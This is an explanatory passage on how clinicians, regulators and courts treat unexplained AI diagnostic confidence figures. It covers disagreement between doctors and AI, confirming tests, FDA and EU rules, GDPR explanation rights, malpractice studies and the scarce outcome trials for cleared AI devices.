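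*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that even approximate explanations help clinicians justify decisions they made with AI. They may help in that they give the doctor something to tell the patient. But if the explanation does not match what the model did, the doctor is passing on a false reason in good faith, and an honest account of the test results would be better.

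### When the clinician and the AI disagree

The doctor most needs guidance when the AI's answer conflicts with their own. Pozzi and colleagues examine three common proposals.

The philosophers Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a practitioner who wants to believe what is most likely true should defer to a superior AI system, although they worry about its effect on patient-centred care. Pozzi and colleagues object that claims of superiority are often inflated, and that the doctor may have evidence the AI lacks, such as the patient's appearance and account of the illness.

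Another option is to let the human overrule the machine. Many guidelines require that doctors be able to do this but rarely specify when they should. Overruling can also cause harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 accident on the Smiler rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers, in which five people were seriously injured after a human overrode a computerised safety system.

Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose asking a second doctor whenever the AI contradicts the first. The two doctors can exchange reasons, but this takes time that a patient with an embolism may not have, and the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. The proposal also leaves cases where the AI and the first doctor agree unexamined.

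The emergency results for MAI-DxO give a rough idea of the stakes. Suppose an AI is right about 80 percent of patients and a doctor about 47 percent, that their errors are unrelated, and that they never make the same wrong diagnosis. They would then disagree on 624 of every 1,000 patients.

| Who is right when they disagree | Patients | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI | 424 | 68% |
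| Only the doctor | 94 | 15% |
| Neither | 106 | 17% |

If the doctor has to pick one of the two answers and knows nothing else, the AI's is the better choice. But the disagreement lowers the chance that the AI is right from 80 to 68 percent, so neither answer is reliable enough to justify a treatment that requires 90 percent confidence.

Agreement between the doctor and the AI can also be misleading. If they made the same wrong diagnosis in half of the 106 cases that both got wrong, they would agree about 429 patients and be wrong about 53 of them, or about one in eight. Pozzi and colleagues cite the term "false confirmation" for cases in which the AI makes a doctor more confident in a shared mistake.

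They favour treating disagreement as a reason to look again. The doctor can gather more evidence, repeat a test, revise the estimate of how severe the disease is, or choose a different treatment. Dr Parker might give a short course of the blood thinner as a compromise between the AI's recommendation and her original plan. This could be sensible, but it isn't automatically safer than either option. If the clot needs full treatment, a short course may fail to control it while still exposing the patient to a risk of bleeding.

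Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every kind of disagreement. They are probably right, since a doctor needs to look at the scan again if the dispute is about what it shows, but talk to the patient if it is about bleeding risk. But leaving everything to the doctor's discretion is also risky, because in the pooled experiments described earlier, professionals who were wrong often kept their own answer when the AI was right. A hospital could at least require the doctor to record the disagreement and the reason for the decision, and later compare these with the outcome.

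### Reversibility, urgency and a confirming test

A confirming test can make the decision depend much less on the AI's figure. Suppose that, for the earlier treatment with a 90 percent threshold, a test detects 95 percent of ill patients and correctly clears 95 percent of healthy ones. Its cost and discomfort total 2 units per 100 patients, where 1 unit is the benefit of treating one ill patient.

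| Net benefit per 100 patients | True chance of disease 97% | True chance of disease 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | +70 | −200 |
| Do not treat | 0 | 0 |
| Test, then treat if positive | +89 | +51 |

Testing first is the best choice in both columns, so the doctor doesn't need to know which column the patient is in. A possible cancer flagged by an AI can therefore be a good reason for a biopsy even if it would be a poor reason for surgery. But the test has to be independent of the AI's mistakes. The same feature may cause a second program to misread the same X-ray, and then a positive result adds little.

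Urgency reduces the value of testing, because the patient may get worse while waiting. In this example, if ill patients lose more than about a fifth of the benefit of treatment by waiting, a doctor who can rely on the 97 percent figure should treat at once. If the true chance is 70 percent, immediate treatment does more harm than good, however urgent the case. Checking the figure beforehand is therefore more important for emergencies, when there is no time to do it at the bedside.

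If the doctor can stop the treatment early, treating a patient who doesn't have the disease does less harm, so the threshold for treating is lower. Suppose a patient can start a drug tonight and stop tomorrow if a lab result rules out the disease, and that one unnecessary dose does a quarter as much harm as a necessary one does good. The threshold is then a 20 percent chance of disease, and the doctor should start the drug whether the true chance is 97 percent or 70 percent. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a patient with sepsis goes untreated overnight.

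Acting on an unexplained figure is hardest to defend when the treatment is harmful and permanent and no other test is available. One safeguard is to require the lower end of the figure's confidence interval to exceed the threshold. For the hospital described earlier that had checked only 30 answers, the lower end was 83 percent, below a threshold of 90 percent. With 1,000 answers, it was about 96 percent. Under this rule, doctors will sometimes withhold a treatment that would have helped on average, but they will not give an irreversible treatment based on a figure checked against only a few answers.

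## What do regulators and courts require?

In the United States and the European Union, a company can legally sell a diagnostic program that displays "97%" without giving a reason. American law exempts some software from regulation if the vendor reveals the basis for its recommendations, and European law gives some patients a right to an explanation. Most programs that read medical images fall outside both rules, so the main legal safeguard is the evidence that regulators want to see before a program goes on sale.

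### The American exemption for decision support

The FDA regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless Congress has exempted it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software that meets four criteria, which the agency interprets in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

1. The software is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
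2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health care professional. Software that advises patients is a device.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

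All four criteria depend on what the software is for. A general chatbot may therefore escape device regulation if its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis, even if doctors use it for that.

The FDA recommends that vendors meet the fourth criterion by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of clinical studies. The output should show relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing or unexpected values. Because these are recommendations, a vendor can meet the criterion in another way.

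The FDA gives the example of a program that reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. The vendor discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from 10 sites. The FDA would still treat the program as a device because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the development and test data were independent, or which variables influenced the result most.

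A "97%" given on its own would fail for the same reasons. But the FDA's list doesn't mention calibration, so a vendor could disclose everything on it without showing that answers given at 97 percent confidence are right 97 percent of the time.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its previous guidance on the exemption in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought the guidance imposed conditions that were not in the statute. The new version is looser, and the agency issued it without asking for public comment.

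The biggest change concerns software that gives a single answer. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain that the 2022 guidance treated any program that gave one specific output, or a risk score for a specific disease, as a device. The FDA still says that a specific diagnostic output fails the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency can reverse this policy at any time.

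In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and lab results. It may present just one diagnosis if the alternatives are "highly improbable". Calibration matters more here, because the program's own probabilities may determine which alternatives seem improbable. An overconfident program would omit the other diagnoses too often, and doctors seldom notice when the right diagnosis is missing.

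The tolerance does not cover urgent decisions. It can apply to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not to one that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the line between the two is unclear in the guidance.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a set of slides, confirms that the agency now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead of the third. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when a doctor has no time to consider other information. The move makes little practical difference because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being classed as a device, so an alarm for sepsis or stroke is still a device.

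The new guidance also seems to accept less detailed disclosure. It recommends summarizing the general approach and warns against "information overload". Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

### Software that reads images

A program that analyses X-rays, mammograms or photographs of skin fails the first criterion, so it is a device even if it gives clear reasons for its output. The vendor doesn't have to let doctors review the basis of the program's recommendations to sell it. The same is true of sepsis alarms and other urgent tools, which leave doctors the least time to think. For all these products, the FDA reviews the vendor's evidence instead of relying on doctors to review the reasons.

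In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that vendors of AI devices explain any calibration of the model's output. For continuous risk scores, the agency lists calibration plots among the suitable methods of evaluation. It also wants the public summary to describe the statistical confidence of the predictions, and the labelling to explain what the output means. A vendor that followed this advice would have to tell doctors whether "97%" was a probability of disease or a position on the company's own scale.

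The draft is not binding, however, and the FDA has yet to finalise it. The agency has put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority guidance. The draft's examples of performance measures for the labelling include AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value, but no measure of calibration. A vendor could therefore show calibration results to the agency and leave them out of the information for doctors.

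The FDA also warns that models may rely on shortcuts, such as a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas. It generally wants test data from sites that did not supply the development data, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse American sites. Such tests would still miss shortcuts that also work at the new sites, such as chest drains.

The draft also warns about systems that decline to answer some cases. It describes two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which rejects more photographs as poor quality. If those photographs are actually difficult cases, that app will look more accurate than the other. The FDA recommends recalculating the results as if the model had got every rejected case wrong. For example, an app that answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 776 right is 97 percent accurate on the cases it answers, but 77.6 percent accurate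 under this assumption.

The agency does not ask vendors of these devices to give a rationale for each answer. It accepts that a full explanation of a deep neural network may not be feasible, and warns that badly designed explanation tools can "significantly mislead users". Vendors that include such tools should test them with the people who will use them.

### Three devices out of 1,357

Most AI devices reach the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway, which requires a vendor to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for public evidence that these products improve patients' health.

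| Evidence found | AI devices |
|---|---|
| FDA clearance or approval by December 5, 2025 | 1,357 |
| A registered trial | 34 |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 |
| A peer-reviewed publication | 12 |
| A test of patient outcomes, such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions | 3 |

Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. The main endpoint in 28 of the 34 trials was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure.

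The search probably missed some trials. Abulibdeh and colleagues took registration numbers from the FDA's summaries of 510(k) devices, which may not mention trials that began after clearance or that hospitals ran themselves. An automated search of published papers would have found only some of these. The researchers also say that a lack of public evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA has access to information that doctors can't see.

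Even a complete count would not show how many confidence figures are trustworthy. A program with well-calibrated figures may fail to help patients if doctors ignore it or have no effective treatment to offer. An outcome trial can also show that a program helps patients on average even if it is right only 60 percent of the time when it reports 97 percent confidence.

In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez calls clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end". He suggests that radiology practices ask vendors for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, whether the trial's patients resemble the practice's own, and which patients were excluded. To interpret a confidence figure, a practice would also need to ask for a calibration plot.

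### Disclosure in health records

A separate federal rule covers predictive tools inside electronic health records, many of which the FDA does not review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that since January 2025, certified record software has had to give users 31 facts about each tool, including its developer, funder, training data, known limits, validation and performance. Developers also have to manage the tool's risks.

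Both requirements end on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets the certification rules, removed them in October as part of a wider deregulation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the same rule abolishes 14 certification criteria and revises seven.

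Nonalgorithmic reports that the agency gave three reasons for removing the disclosures: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some commenters argued that the disclosures' real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors treating patients.

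That objection is convincing. Doctors can't calibrate a sepsis score during a shift, but a hospital committee could use the validation results to decide whether to buy the tool and what to check first. From December 28, the hospital will have to secure this information in its contract with the vendor, which may be difficult for a small hospital with little bargaining power.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates diagnostic software as a medical device, and its AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. Most diagnostic AI counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it before sale. Three articles of the Act set duties for the vendor, and a fourth gives some people a right to an explanation.

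| Article | What it requires | What it gives a patient told only "97 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Instructions that state the system's accuracy and limits and help users interpret its output | A doctor who can look up what the figure means |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee the system, watch for automation bias and override it | A doctor who can reject the figure |
| 15 | An appropriate level of accuracy, with the measures stated in the instructions | A tested accuracy, but not necessarily a calibrated figure |
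| 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Usually nothing, because the article excludes most diagnostic software |

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, says the EU AI Act requires explanations from those who use high-risk systems. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to uses listed in Annex III. These include emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnostic software, which is high-risk because of the rules on medical devices. A patient like the one in Ankolekar's opening example, whose lung scan comes back with an 87 percent probability of cancer, would therefore usually have no claim under Article 86.

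The duties for medical devices have not started. The Act originally set them to start on August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. For the Annex III uses, it proposed moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

### The right to an explanation under data protection law

Patients may have a stronger claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies. It entitles people subject to a decision based solely on automated processing to meaningful information about the logic involved.

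In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a credit check (C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). A phone company had refused a woman a contract that cost 10 euros a month because an automated assessment found her credit insufficient. The court held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied, in a form she could understand. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must submit the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to the information.

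By that standard, neither "97 percent" nor a list of the network's parameters is an explanation. For a risk model, it could be enough to tell a patient that the figure would have been 60 percent without a history of smoking. This would be much harder to do for an image network. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible rationale that does not reflect how the system reached its answer.

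But the ruling helps only if the decision was automated. Ankolekar notes that a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their right to an explanation. An earlier ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA (2023) may extend that right to some of these cases. The court found that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A patient could argue the same about a program's diagnosis if the doctor accepts nearly every answer it gives, although a diagnosis differs from a loan and a court might not agree.

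A patient without a right to an explanation can still ask for a copy of their personal data. This would normally include the confidence figure and the information about them used to produce it.

### Malpractice

In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor fell short of what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused the harm. An AI's recommendation is evidence about what the doctor knew, but it does not replace that standard. Few courts have ruled on AI diagnosis so far, so the best guides are legal analysis and experiments with mock jurors.

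Price, Gerke and Cohen conclude in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors are safest from liability if they follow the usual standard of care. A doctor who departs from it on an AI's advice risks liability if the patient is harmed. A doctor who rejects unusual advice and gives standard care is probably safe, even if the AI was right. This discourages doctors from using an AI in the cases where it could improve on normal practice.

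Jurors may judge doctors partly by whether they followed an AI's advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors whose patients had come to harm. Participants judged doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care more favourably than those who rejected it. Rejecting advice to give unusual care did not protect doctors in the same way.

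*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which participants considered a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73 percent sided with the patient if the AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too.

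This could push doctors to follow confident answers that they believe are wrong. It is also unfair to some of them, because the patients who sue are not a random sample. In the earlier mammography example, one flag in 38 was a cancer. A radiologist who dismissed all 38 would be right 37 times, but a jury would hear only about the missed cancer. A score of 97 beside that image would look damning, even if most images with that score showed no cancer.

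Disclosing error rates can correct this impression. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, fewer sided with the patient. A hospital that records its software's error rates may therefore help its doctors in court as well as in the clinic. A doctor who overrides the software can also write down why at the time, which is better evidence than an explanation given after a patient has been harmed.

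Patients can also sue the vendor. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that 510(k) clearance does not generally protect a manufacturer from such claims, partly because the process focuses on equivalence rather than safety. A new EU directive will give patients a clearer way to sue over products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely but the technology is too complex for the patient to prove it.

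### Stricter or looser rules

Supporters of looser rules argue that regulation delays useful software. The US health department expects ONC's deregulation to save $1.55 billion, according to Nonalgorithmic. Ankolekar adds that transparency requirements can push developers towards simpler, less accurate models. This is a reasonable objection to requiring a rationale for every answer, especially since rationales have done little to help doctors reject wrong advice.

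The objection that a rule would force vendors to simplify their models or reveal trade secrets is much weaker against a rule that requires only evidence about the confidence figure itself, because a calibration plot requires neither. A vendor that has tested its software against known diagnoses already has most of the data for the plot.

Small hospitals would also struggle to do these checks alone. Each would need years to collect the roughly 33,000 mammograms that the usual rule of thumb requires for a calibration curve, and the vendor might replace the model before then. A vendor can pool cases from many hospitals, but each hospital would still need a smaller check on its own patients.

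Public oversight can also reveal problems that users would not otherwise hear about. Nonalgorithmic describes records from a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62 percent of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84 percent after human review, so reviewers approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

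Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that new drugs need clinical trials before approval, while AI devices can reach patients without them. According to AuntMinnie's summary, they propose that vendors first test a device on varied past cases, then on at least 500 patients in real care around the time of clearance, and later on at least 2,000 patients in trials at several centres.

Those study sizes would be a clear improvement for common conditions, but they are too small to check a confidence figure for a rare one. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a study of 500 would include about three cancers and a study of 2,000 about 12. A rule for confidence figures would have to set a minimum number of patients with the disease as well as a minimum total.
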